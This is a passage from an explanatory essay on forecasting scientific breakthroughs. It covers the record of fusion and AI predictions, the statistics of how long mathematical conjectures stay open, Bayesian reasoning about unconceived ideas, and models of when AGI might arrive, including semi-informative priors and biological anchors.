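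Later forecasts were conditional. In a 1976 plan, the US government's energy research agency estimated that a demonstration fusion power station could be running by about 1990 with the largest of five budgets, but would never be built with the smallest. Funding later fell below even the smallest budget, so supporters of fusion can fairly reply that the forecast was never tested. Fusion also faced obstacles other than money. In 2006, governments representing more than half of the world's population signed an agreement to build ITER, a giant tokamak in France, and expected its first plasma in 2016. Under the project's 2024 schedule, research will begin in 2034 and full-power fusion experiments in 2039.

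In December 2022 an American laboratory fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. It was the first fusion experiment to release more energy than its target received, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Private companies now promise power stations within a few years, but as of 2026 no fusion plant supplies a grid.

### The first forecasts of AI

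In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues asked for money to bring ten researchers to Dartmouth College the following summer. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in two months. Armstrong and colleagues judge this forecast wildly inaccurate, but think it would have seemed the most reliable one available because the forecasters knew more about computers than almost anyone else and had divided the problem into parts.

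By 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had written a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work of logic. Encouraged by early programs like this, Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. Both predictions came true decades late. A program settled a sixty-year-old question in algebra in 1996, and a computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997.

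Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both deadlines passed long ago without anyone building such a machine. Simon and Minsky had reason to believe that intelligent machines were possible, but they treated success on well-defined problems, such as those in logic, as partial progress on all the others.

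The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disputed this step in 1965, arguing that early successes would not carry over because much of human thought depends on skills and context that programmers could not write down as rules. Armstrong and colleagues call his work very prescient, even though he was an outsider and the Dartmouth group had every apparent advantage. They add that his hostility towards the field made researchers less likely to learn from him. Dreyfus was less reliable on particular tasks. For example, he mocked the chess programs of the time but lost to one in 1967.

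### The forecasts people remember

Books of quotations rarely include scientists who correctly dismissed a hopeless idea. People repeat Rutherford's remark because it was badly wrong and soon disproved. Armstrong and colleagues themselves open a discussion of predictions with a Boeing engineer's boast that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which carried ten people.

Selective retelling can make scientists' dismissals look much less reliable than they are. Suppose scientists confidently dismiss 1,000 ideas and are right about 950. Writers retell 40 of the 50 mistakes because they are funny, but only five of the correct dismissals. Someone who reads all 45 stories will conclude that scientists are wrong 89% of the time when they call something impossible, although the true figure is 5%.

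Successful forecasts are subject to the same selection effect. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells had a scientist discover how to release atomic energy in 1933, the year Szilard thought of the chain reaction, and put the first atomic engines in industry in 1953. Novelists have invented many other dates, so a few were likely to match real events by chance. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi cites a more recent case, a story posted online in July 2026 in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November, the day the Lean community certified the real proof. In the same story, somebody overturns Gödel's work in February 2027. Gödel's most famous results are proved theorems, so the story's writer was evidently not making careful forecasts.

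Anecdotes can therefore support either side, since someone who expects a breakthrough can cite Rutherford and a sceptic can cite fusion. Even Hilbert's ranking is suspect as evidence. Siegel had a special reason to remember it because he had worked out his own proof about 2 to the power √2, and fewer people would have repeated the story if Hilbert had been right. A writer who wanted to show Hilbert as pessimistic could cite another story, in which he said that if he woke after a thousand years he would first ask whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

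A fairer test needs a sample chosen without regard to how the forecasts turned out. Two attempts come close, one using predictions about AI and the other using mathematical conjectures.

### Counting the predictions of AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 and gathered by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whether it was made in the 1960s or the 2000s. The dates showed no sign of converging. Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', and predictions that had already failed looked like those whose dates were still to come.

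In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested why forecasters so often choose twenty years. A date two decades off is near enough to attract attention, but far enough away that a series of breakthroughs people can only vaguely imagine could happen first. Bhabha, Cockcroft and Simon all chose it. Forecasters who do so also get little correction, because they may have retired by the time the date arrives.

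The sample is biased because it includes only people who chose to publish a date. Someone who thought AI was three centuries away, or who had no idea, had less reason to publish one. The study is therefore better evidence about published predictions than about what researchers privately believed. It found that experts' knowledge did not visibly improve their dates, which doesn't show that experts know nothing useful.

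### How long conjectures stay open

A mathematical conjecture is a precise claim that nobody has proved or disproved, so it is usually easy to tell when one has been settled. In 2014, researchers at the forecasting project AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved. They updated the list in 2020. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a half-life of 117 years, meaning that about half of the conjectures were still open 117 years after they were posed.

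The researchers could not average the waiting times because many conjectures were still open. They used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each age at which a conjecture was solved, the method takes the conjectures known to have been open until that age and calculates the fraction that stayed open. It then multiplies these fractions together. Suppose one of ten conjectures is solved at age 5, so 9/10 stay open. Two others are only 20 years old today, so they drop out of the count after that age. If one of the remaining seven is solved at age 40, 6/7 of them stay open. The estimated share still open after 40 years is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%.

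An exponential curve fitted the data closely, which means that a conjecture's chance of being solved in the next year was about the same whatever its age. With a half-life of 117 years, the chance is:

1 − 2^(−1/117) ≈ 0.6% per year

On this curve, a conjecture has about a 6% chance of being solved within ten years and about a 26% chance within fifty. The Riemann hypothesis went unsolved for 167 years, which was not unusual, since 37% of conjectures would last at least that long.

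AI Impacts warns that the sample contains only conjectures that people remember. A conjecture that somebody settles within a month may never get a name or a Wikipedia article, and remaining open for a century is part of what makes a conjecture famous. This would make the estimated half-life too long for conjectures in general, though it might be about right for famous ones.

The Millennium Prize Problems provide a small check on the rate of 0.6% a year. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, before anyone knew which would be solved. At that rate, one would expect mathematicians to solve about one of the seven in 25 years, and they solved exactly one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between September and November 2026, AI helped solve two more, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids and the Riemann hypothesis. At the same rate, the expected number of solutions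 in those three months was about 0.01.

Claude's forecast had much the same flaw as the curve. thezvi reports that Claude, when asked how likely such an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis was to succeed within 40 days, answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The half-life of 117 years gives 0.06% for any 40-day period. Both estimates would have been reasonable for most of the previous century. They failed because the way people solve such problems had changed, and a base rate drawn from the old way could not reflect that.

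### Eventual success, dates and difficulty

Forecasts that somebody would *eventually* make a discovery have a better record than forecasts with dates. People did release atomic energy, prove all three of Hilbert's theorems and build a computer that could beat the world chess champion. But the comparison is biased towards forecasts without dates, because they can almost never be proven wrong. A fusion power station or an HIV vaccine, for example, may still arrive next century. Conjectures allow a stricter test because one can set the time limit in advance. Before the recent AI results, someone who expected mathematicians to settle a given famous conjecture within fifty years would have been wrong about three times out of four.

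Forecasts that gave dates missed by decades in both directions. Many of the overly optimistic ones came from people seeking support or announcing a programme, such as the Dartmouth group, the cancer campaigners and Heckler. The overly pessimistic ones came mostly from experts who had judged the methods they knew to be inadequate, as Rutherford did with protons and Tao with the AI of October 2026. Five well-known cases can't establish a general rule, but they do give a reason to ask whether a forecaster needs funding and whether a sceptic has considered any method other than the current one.

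Losing a bet about a date does not prove poor judgement. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won. Litt's side was still a good bet if the true chance was below 50%, and almost everybody thought it was far lower. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the expected date was still in the 2040s in July 2026, and had moved only to 2035 just before the announcement of a proof. thezvi cautions that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations had probably moved further.

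Experts' rankings of difficulty look poor, but the evidence is thin. A random ordering of Hilbert's three problems would be exactly backwards one time in six. In AI, Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over the summer of 1966, but computers couldn't reliably recognise everyday objects in photographs until the 2010s. By then a computer had beaten the world champion at chess, which most people find much harder than recognising a cup.

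Such rankings might go wrong because a problem's difficulty depends partly on the idea that will solve it, which the person doing the ranking does not have. Gelfond's first breakthrough on the third problem in Hilbert's ranking, in 1929, grew out of work on a different question, about functions that take whole-number values at whole numbers. George Pólya had published a key result on that question in 1915, about five years before Hilbert told his audience that none of them would live to see the proof.

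## How can a probability be put on a discovery nobody has thought of?

Forecasters usually turn evidence into probabilities with Bayes' rule, which works on a list of hypotheses. The forecaster gives each hypothesis a starting probability, works out how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and adjusts the probabilities to match. An idea that nobody has thought of is not on the list, so the forecaster can't give it a starting probability or work out how likely the evidence would be if it were true.

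Aronowitz, in *The Problem of New Theories*, gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that their roommate went shopping. They find pears in the fridge and raise this to about 80%. Then they notice that the pears still have leaves and carry no stickers, and it occurs to them that Nina, a friend who grows pears, may have made a surprise visit. They had already divided all their probability between "my roommate shopped" and "nobody shopped", so there is none left for the possibility that Nina brought the pears.

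The statistician George Barnard raised the general problem with Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, in a discussion published in 1962 and excerpted in Barnard (2015), *The “catch-all” factor*. He pointed out that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses covers every possibility, and he thought people could never list every hypothesis that might explain some data.

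### "Something else"

One remedy is to end the list with an entry for everything missing from it, which philosophers call the *catch-all hypothesis*. Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, recommended it in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind, and John Earman examined it in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). When somebody thinks of a new theory, its starting probability comes out of the catch-all's.

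Earman worried that this supply would run down. If the catch-all starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first theory gets 5% and the fifth gets about 0.3%, merely because it came later. One could reply that Bayes' rule applies only between scientific revolutions, and that scientists start afresh after each one. Earman answered that if a revolution is any occasion on which scientists take probability out of the catch-all, revolutions happen "with monotonous frequency".

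A worse problem appears when evidence comes in. Suppose doctors have two theories of a disease, A and B. They give each 45% and leave 10% for C, "some other cause". An experiment then produces a result that had a 10% chance if A is right and a 1% chance if B is right. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of C is:

P(C, given the result) = 0.1x / (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.1x)

x is the *likelihood* of C, the chance of this result if the cause is something else. Nobody can calculate x, because "some other cause" covers countless theories, some of which would make the result almost certain and others almost impossible. The probability of C falls to 2% if x is 1% and rises to 65% if x is 90%. The doctors can still conclude that A is now ten times as probable as B, because x cancels out of that comparison, but they can't work out how probable either theory is. Shimony himself advised against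 giving the catch-all a number.

Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, warn that it isn't always safe to leave out a theory that began with a low probability, such as C at 10%, even if nobody has thought of it yet. Leaving it out is most dangerous when the evidence was improbable on every known theory, as it is here.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that the catch-all makes sense if it means every other way the world might be, since nobody can conceive of that whole set. They accept a more modest version, the *subjective catch-all*, which stands for whatever a particular person suspects they have missed. People often reason with such vague possibilities. For example, a commuter deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for an unusual incident on the road without picturing a collision or a swooping magpie.

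An unidentified breakthrough is less vague than a catch-all, because the forecaster has decided what would count as success. People would recognise the breakthrough if it happened, so the forecaster can try to estimate its probability from records of similar events.

### Before and after the idea arrives

When a person starts to consider a possibility that had not occurred to them before, philosophers call it *awareness growth*. Most research on it concerns what the person should believe afterwards. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, under which the old possibilities keep their proportions:

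P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

P is the person's credence before the new idea and P⁺ is their credence after it. In Aronowitz's kitchen example, the person first gives 80% to "my roommate shopped" and 20% to "nobody shopped", a ratio of four to one. If they then give 30% to the new possibility that Nina visited, the rule divides the remaining 70% in the same ratio, into 56% and 14%.

Steele and Stefánsson show in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that this can't be right in general, because a new idea may favour one of the old possibilities over another. Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity. When Einstein proposed it, they had reason to change their relative confidence in claims they already understood, such as the claim that everyone would measure the same speed of light however fast they were moving. Similarly, the thought of farm pears may make the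 roommate's shopping trip seem less likely if the roommate always goes to a supermarket.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for which old credences people should keep. Aronowitz replies that their account allows so many kinds of change that it is hard to see what could count against it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes a two-stage process in which people first revise their set of possibilities and then extend their beliefs to the new set.

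These proposals are of limited use to a forecaster, who needs a number before anyone has had the idea. Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle called *Awareness Reflection* for people who expect their awareness to grow. If nothing else will change, a person's credence now should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. In one of their examples, someone deciding whether to go to the beach gives sunshine 40%, cloud 40%, and some other weather they can't call to mind 20%. Suppose they think they are equally likely to give the other weather 40% or 10% once they know what it is. The average is 25%, so they should raise the 20% to 25% now.

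The principle keeps a forecaster's probabilities consistent but doesn't provide a starting probability. To estimate one, forecasters have used records of how often new things turn up and how long people have waited for them.

### The chance that the next find is new

During the Second World War, the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the chance of meeting something that is missing from a sample. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published the method and credited Turing. If a sample contains N items, and n₁ of them are the only one of their kind, the *Good–Turing estimate* is:

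chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose a naturalist catches 100 beetles, and 12 of them are the only members of their species in the catch. The chance that the next beetle belongs to a species not yet caught is about 12%, because each of those 12 would have been a new species if the naturalist had caught it last.

Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, traces the problem back to the essay that introduced Bayes's theorem in 1764. Richard Price, who wrote its appendix, imagined throwing a solid with an unknown number of faces and remarked that the first throw shows only that it has the face thrown. In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan suggested a rule for such cases. If people knew of t kinds at the start and have since made N observations, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is:

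1 / (N + t + 1)

Zabell explains the rule with an urn that holds one coloured ball for each known kind and one black ball. A person draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the ball is black, they put it back with a ball of a new colour instead. With three known kinds and 16 draws, the chance of drawing the black ball next is 1/20, or 5%. If the black ball is five times as likely to be drawn as any other ball, the chance rises to 5/24, or 21%. Anyone applying the rule has to choose how much weight to give the black ball.

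Zabell shows that the rule follows from a few general assumptions, so it is less arbitrary than it looks. One is that the order of the observations carries no information. That assumption is reasonable for beetles but not for discoveries, which build on one another. For example, biologists could not edit genes before they knew genes existed.

Even where these estimates work, they cover only part of what a forecaster needs to know. Suppose a historian sorts 40 past advances in AI by type and finds six that are the only ones of their type. The estimate gives a 15% chance that the next advance will be of a new type. It doesn't show when that advance will come or whether it will help with the problem at hand.

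### Estimating from the wait so far

Other methods start from how long people have already waited. Laplace's *rule of succession* gives the probability of success on the next attempt after s successes in N attempts as:

(s + 1) / (N + 2)

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains that Laplace's rule of succession is like adding two imaginary attempts to the record, one of which succeeded. After N failures and no successes, the chance of success next time is 1/(N + 2). The chance of t more failures is the product of the yearly chances of failure, (N + 1)/(N + 2), (N + 2)/(N + 3), and so on, which simplifies to (N + 1)/(N + 1 + t).

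A second method assumes a *constant hazard rate*, meaning the chance of success is the same every year. If the rate is λ, the chance of at least one success within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). A forecaster can estimate λ by dividing the number of past successes by the years they took, so four breakthroughs in 24 years give a rate of one every six years. If the record has no successes, the forecaster has to estimate the rate from other problems.

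Scott Alexander has applied *Lindy's law* to new AI paradigms. Under this law, after a wait of a years, the chance of waiting more than t further years is a/(a + t). Setting t equal to a gives 50%, so the median further wait is as long as the wait so far. The formula follows if the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the total wait. The further wait exceeds t years only when less than a/(a + t) of the total wait has passed, and the chance of that is then a/(a + t).

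For a problem that researchers have tried to solve for 30 years without success, the three methods give:

| Method | Chance of success within t more years, after a years of failure | Chance within the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, one attempt a year | t / (a + 1 + t) | 24% |
| Constant hazard rate of 0.6% a year | 1 − e^(−λt) | 6% |
| Constant hazard rate of 2% a year | 1 − e^(−λt) | 18% |
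| Lindy's law | t / (a + t) | 25% |

Laplace's rule and Lindy's law nearly agree because their formulas differ only by the added 1, so their agreement is not independent confirmation of either.

The rate of 0.6% comes from AI Impacts' study of mathematical conjectures. Lindy's law implies that a conjecture that has been open for ten years has a 50% chance of being settled in the next ten, but in the study the chance was only about 6%. The sample is biased towards conjectures that stayed open long enough to become famous, but the result still shows that Lindy's law can be badly wrong for young problems.

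The law's assumption about the present can also be disputed. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the people who ask when AGI will come are not spread evenly over the years. If their number doubles every five years until AGI arrives, about half of all the people who ever ask will do so in the last five years, so a typical one should expect AGI within about five years, however long the field has existed. Counting people instead of years can thus shorten a forecast from decades to a few years, and the wait so far gives no reason to prefer either count.

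All these methods also assume that people will keep making discoveries the way they did before. That stopped being true of famous conjectures in 2026, when AI began to help solve them.

### Semi-informative priors for AGI

Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used this kind of reasoning to estimate when AGI would arrive. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year the Dartmouth meeting launched AI as a field. Since then, this person had learned only how much work and computing power went into AI each year, and that nobody had built AGI. Davidson asked what this person should believe in 2021.

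Laplace's rule, applied to 64 years of failure to build AGI, gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the field's first year and a 91% chance within its first ten, which would have been unreasonably high even by the Dartmouth group's optimistic standards.

He replaced the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year of serious work. If this is 1/X, then in his preferred version the chance of t more years of failure after N years of failure is:

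(X − 1 + N) / (X − 1 + N + t)

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. To choose a better value, Davidson considered how often people succeed at comparable projects, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He settled on an X between 100 and 1,000. If X is 300, the chance of failure through 2036 is 363/379, so the chance of AGI by then is about 4%. He called the results *semi-informative priors*. A prior is a probability that someone holds before looking at more detailed evidence.

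The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. When Davidson counted researchers' work instead of years, his central estimate rose to 8%, and when he counted the computing power used in AI, it rose to 15%. Research work and computing power were both growing fast, so the next 16 years would contain many more attempts than most earlier 16-year periods. He then averaged over several versions, including one in which AGI is impossible, which he gave a starting weight of 10%, and got about 8% by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

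Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors”* explains the model as a series of yearly trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, thought the idea of a first trial made no sense and an estimate built on it was "useless". Davidson had argued that the trials need not literally be separate and independent, since the model is only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might take. But he agreed that the first-trial probability was the most important input and very hard to determine.

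His figures are now out of date. If the isolated person learns only that six more years have passed without success, the version that gave 4% by 2036 now gives less than 3%. Forecasters who have watched the field have instead raised their estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes the methods that forecasters now rely on. Compute-centric models extend trends in processing power, investment and the computation used to train AI. Forecasters also use prediction markets, expert surveys and trends in what AI systems can do.

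In early 2026, the central estimates from prediction markets and compute-centric models were in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. These methods use far more evidence than Davidson's isolated person had, but forecasters have almost no resolved predictions of AGI with which to check their reliability. Davidson meant his priors as a starting point for people who would then consider such evidence, as later forecasters have done.

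### One, two or three missing breakthroughs

Waiting-time methods treat AGI as a single event. A forecaster who thinks AGI requires particular missing advances can instead estimate how many are missing and how fast such advances arrive. The numbers below are only an illustration.

Suppose the breakthroughs that AGI needs arrive independently, on average once in six years. The number arriving in a period then follows a Poisson distribution, the formula behind Price's model of the apples. If the average number for the period is m, the chances are:

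- At least one: 1 − e^(−m)
- At least two: 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m)
- At least three: 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2)

Over six years m is 1, so the chances are 63%, 26% and 8%. The forecaster doesn't know how many breakthroughs are missing and gives weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 to zero, one, two and three. Assume also that AGI follows within the six years once nothing is missing. The chance of AGI within six years is then:

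0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.08 ≈ 56%

If breakthroughs come only half as often, m is 0.5 and the total falls to 44%:

| Breakthroughs missing | Weight | Six years suffice, at one per six years | Six years suffice, at one per twelve years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 100% | 100% |
| One | 0.3 | 63% | 39% |
| Two | 0.2 | 26% | 9% |
| Three | 0.2 | 8% | 1% |
| Weighted total | | 56% | 44% |

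Halving the rate lowers the probability by only 12 percentage points because more than half of the original 56% comes from the first row, where AGI needs no breakthrough. Someone who is sure that at least one breakthrough is missing has to drop that row and scale up the other weights, which gives 37% at the faster rate.

The number of breakthroughs still missing makes a much bigger difference. At the same faster rate, the total rises to 72% if the weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and falls to 34% if they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Neither set of weights is unreasonable, and there is very little evidence for choosing between them. As Rescher observed, researchers can't count the breakthroughs still to come, although they can roughly count past ones.

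The rate is also easy to overestimate. A history of AI may contain one breakthrough every six years, but the calculation should count only breakthroughs that fill one of the gaps. If only half of them do, the relevant rate is one every twelve years, and the probability is 44%.

The probability also depends on whether researchers can work on the gaps at the same time. In the table, breakthroughs arrive in a single stream, and each one fills one gap. If a separate team works on each gap instead, and each team has an independent 63% chance of success in six years, the chance of filling all three gaps is 0.63³, or 25%, rather than 8%. With the original weights, the total rises from 56% to 62%.

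Finally, the assumption that AGI follows at once is generous. Engineers may need years to turn the last idea into a working system, and any delay would lower every figure in the table.

### What years of failure should change

Suppose six years pass in this example with no AGI and no breakthrough. How far the forecaster should lower the estimate depends on whether they knew the rate.

If forecasters know that breakthroughs come once in six years on average, they learn nothing about the next six years from the quiet ones. Someone sure that exactly one breakthrough was missing should still put the chance of getting it in the next six years at 63%, just as the chance of rolling a six with a fair die is the same after a run of failures. The forecaster with mixed weights should lower their estimate from 56% to 37%, but only because the failure has ruled out the possibility that nothing was missing.

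Usually the forecaster doesn't know the rate. Suppose they initially thought that rates of one breakthrough every six years and one every twelve were equally likely, which gave AGI a 50% chance in the first six years. The probability of six years without a breakthrough is 61% at the slower rate and 37% at the faster one, so after such a period the forecaster should raise their credence in the slower rate from 50% to 62%. This update, together with ruling out the case where nothing was missing, lowers the chance of AGI in the next six years to 26%.

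Laplace's rule and Lindy's law build in this sort of learning, so under both, a longer wait always makes success in the next year less likely. How fast the estimate falls depends on what the forecaster expected at the start. Under Davidson's version with X at 300, the yearly chance of AGI fell only from 1/300 to 1/364 after 64 years of failure. Someone who initially expected that AGI might well take centuries should not be surprised that it didn't come in six decades. Davidson concluded that the failure so far was not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. He thought anyone who put the chance well below 5% must be relying mostly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

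Failure so far can count against a forecast only if success by now would be more likely if the forecast were true than if it were false. The forecast that somebody will one day find something that makes machines intelligent has no date and specifies no method, so no number of failed years or failed methods contradicts it.

A forecaster can make a prediction of an unknown breakthrough testable by attaching probabilities to dates. Suppose they are 90% confident that a problem has a solution, and think that if it does, researchers have a constant 5% chance per year of finding it. After 60 years of failure, their confidence that a solution exists should fall to about 29%. If they refuse to name any rate, they can remain 90% confident forever, because no number of failed years would count as evidence against a solution.

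### Do the numbers only dress up ignorance?

Arithmetic can't add evidence about how many breakthroughs are missing, so the 56% contains no more knowledge than its inputs. Deutsch, who rejects probabilities that don't come from a good explanation, would agree, and a sceptic may say that all these calculations only put numbers on guesses.

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni makes a related argument about people trying to choose the actions that do the most good overall. He argues that their estimates should be severely imprecise, because the possibilities they know about barely constrain how they should model the ones they don't. Such a person would hold a wide range of probabilities instead of a single figure, and might be unable to say which of two actions is better.

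*Unawareness as a computational constraint*, a reply to him, treats unawareness as a limit on how much a person can work out, and argues that ordinary precise probabilities suit the uncertainty left over. People give sensible probabilities to things they could work out but haven't. For example, about one in 21 whole numbers near a billion is prime, so someone who hasn't tested a particular number of that size can reasonably give it a 5% chance of being prime. But that 5% relies on a theorem about how common primes are, and nobody has a similar theorem for how common solutions are among ideas people have not had.

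DiGiovanni's argument is stronger for an altruist comparing all the consequences of an action, which is his own problem, than for someone forecasting a breakthrough. The altruist has to consider kinds of consequence that nobody has imagined, while someone forecasting an Alzheimer's drug can use the record of other drug searches to judge one event that everyone can describe. Much of the argument still applies to AGI, where both the number of missing breakthroughs and the choice of comparable cases are matters of judgement.

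One way to test a probability is to change the inputs that nobody can justify and see how much the answer changes. Laplace's rule holds up for 2036, since the chance of AGI by then would still have been 20% if Davidson had counted 768 months of failure instead of 64 years. It does not hold up for the field's earliest days, because counting in months would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first month. The illustration with missing breakthroughs is also sensitive to its inputs, giving 21% with the pessimistic weights and the slower rate, and 72% with the optimistic weights and the faster rate.

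A forecaster who reports "56%" from such a calculation is therefore claiming far more precision than they have. "Somewhere between 20% and 70%" would be more honest, and it is still informative, because anyone who puts AGI within six years at 95% would have to reject one of the inputs and could say which one. For instance, someone who is nearly certain that today's methods are enough disagrees with the other forecasters about those methods rather than the pace of discovery.

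Whether a range that wide is useful depends on the decision. A government that would prepare for AGI at any probability above 10% can act without narrowing it. An investor who needs better than even odds would have to narrow it first, and evidence about how many breakthroughs are missing would help more with that than a more elaborate formula.

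## Which forecasts of AGI depend on an unidentified breakthrough?

The expected date of AGI depends heavily on how many breakthroughs are missing, and forecasters disagree about the number. Some think researchers already have every major idea they need. Others think one or two are missing, or expect AGI to come from a different paradigm.

Forecasters also disagree about what AGI is. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often predict very different dates.

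### Forecasts that extend current trends

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He expected four existing sources of progress to keep working through 2028:

- pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text
- reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error
- test-time compute, which gives it more computing power to work on each answer
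- agent scaffolding, software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks

Todd (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*) reports that all four methods have kept working and that AI advanced faster than he had projected. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Progress over these 18 months is good evidence that the four methods were still working in October 2026, but not that they will keep working until AGI.

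Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. Her *biological anchors* model works in four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI.
2. Estimate how fast the computation available for training is growing, from trends in chip prices and spending.
3. Estimate how fast better algorithms are reducing the computation needed for a given result.
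4. Find the year in which the available computation becomes sufficient.

Nobody knew the answer to the first step, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. One used the computing capacity of the human brain. Another counted all the computation in animals' nervous systems throughout evolution. Her central estimate for AGI was in the 2050s.

Cotra accounted for future discoveries mainly in the third step of the model. She distinguished steady improvements in algorithms from "breakthrough" progress, which would turn an impossible training task into a feasible one. She relied mostly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown for the steady improvements. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress towards AGI because researchers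 could not measure their progress on a system nobody had built.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of her error to this step. She had assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. One reason for the gap was that AlexNet's task had become easy and had few improvements left to find, while the hardest tasks still had many. Effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently algorithms use it, grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. If AGI needed a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, it would take about 22 years at her rate but only about 12 at the actual one. With corrected figures, a later version of the model by Tom Davidson puts AGI around 2030.

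A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raised another possibility, that social pressure had favoured a respectable-sounding date. If Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, the commenter suggested, she might have adjusted another number to keep that date. A reply pointed out that she had only one suitable study to work from, so she had little choice about the algorithmic progress estimate. The commenter answered that Cotra later shortened her forecast by changing several other inputs, so the model could have produced an earlier date.

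Even a forecast presented as needing no new ideas relies on inventions that nobody has made yet, as projections of Moore's law do. Improvement of 200% a year is the combined effect of many small improvements, so the forecast can still hold if any one idea fails, as long as enough others work.

It also assumes that more of the same progress leads to AGI. In the same online discussion, a defender of extrapolation observed that AI matched people on tasks lasting about six hours, and that this length was doubling about every five months. At that rate, five more years would bring 12 doublings, extending the length to nearly 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. The defender suggested that someone with no other information could consider progress equally likely to be slower than the trend, on it or faster, which implies about a two-thirds chance of AGI within five to ten years. A critic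 replied that the basis of the prediction might be wrong, which could add decades. If long projects need an ability that short tasks don't require, such as learning from months of experience, progress could slow before AI can complete them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra's model implied that AGI was more likely to come early. He expected that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find a new paradigm before the 2050s. Suppose there is a 40% chance that current methods produce AGI by 2050, and a 30% chance that a new paradigm does so if they fail. The total chance of AGI by 2050 is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58%. Astral Codex Ten judges that he was basically right to expect AGI before 2050, although the new paradigm has not appeared and the progress has come from current methods.

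### A few more ideas, and soon

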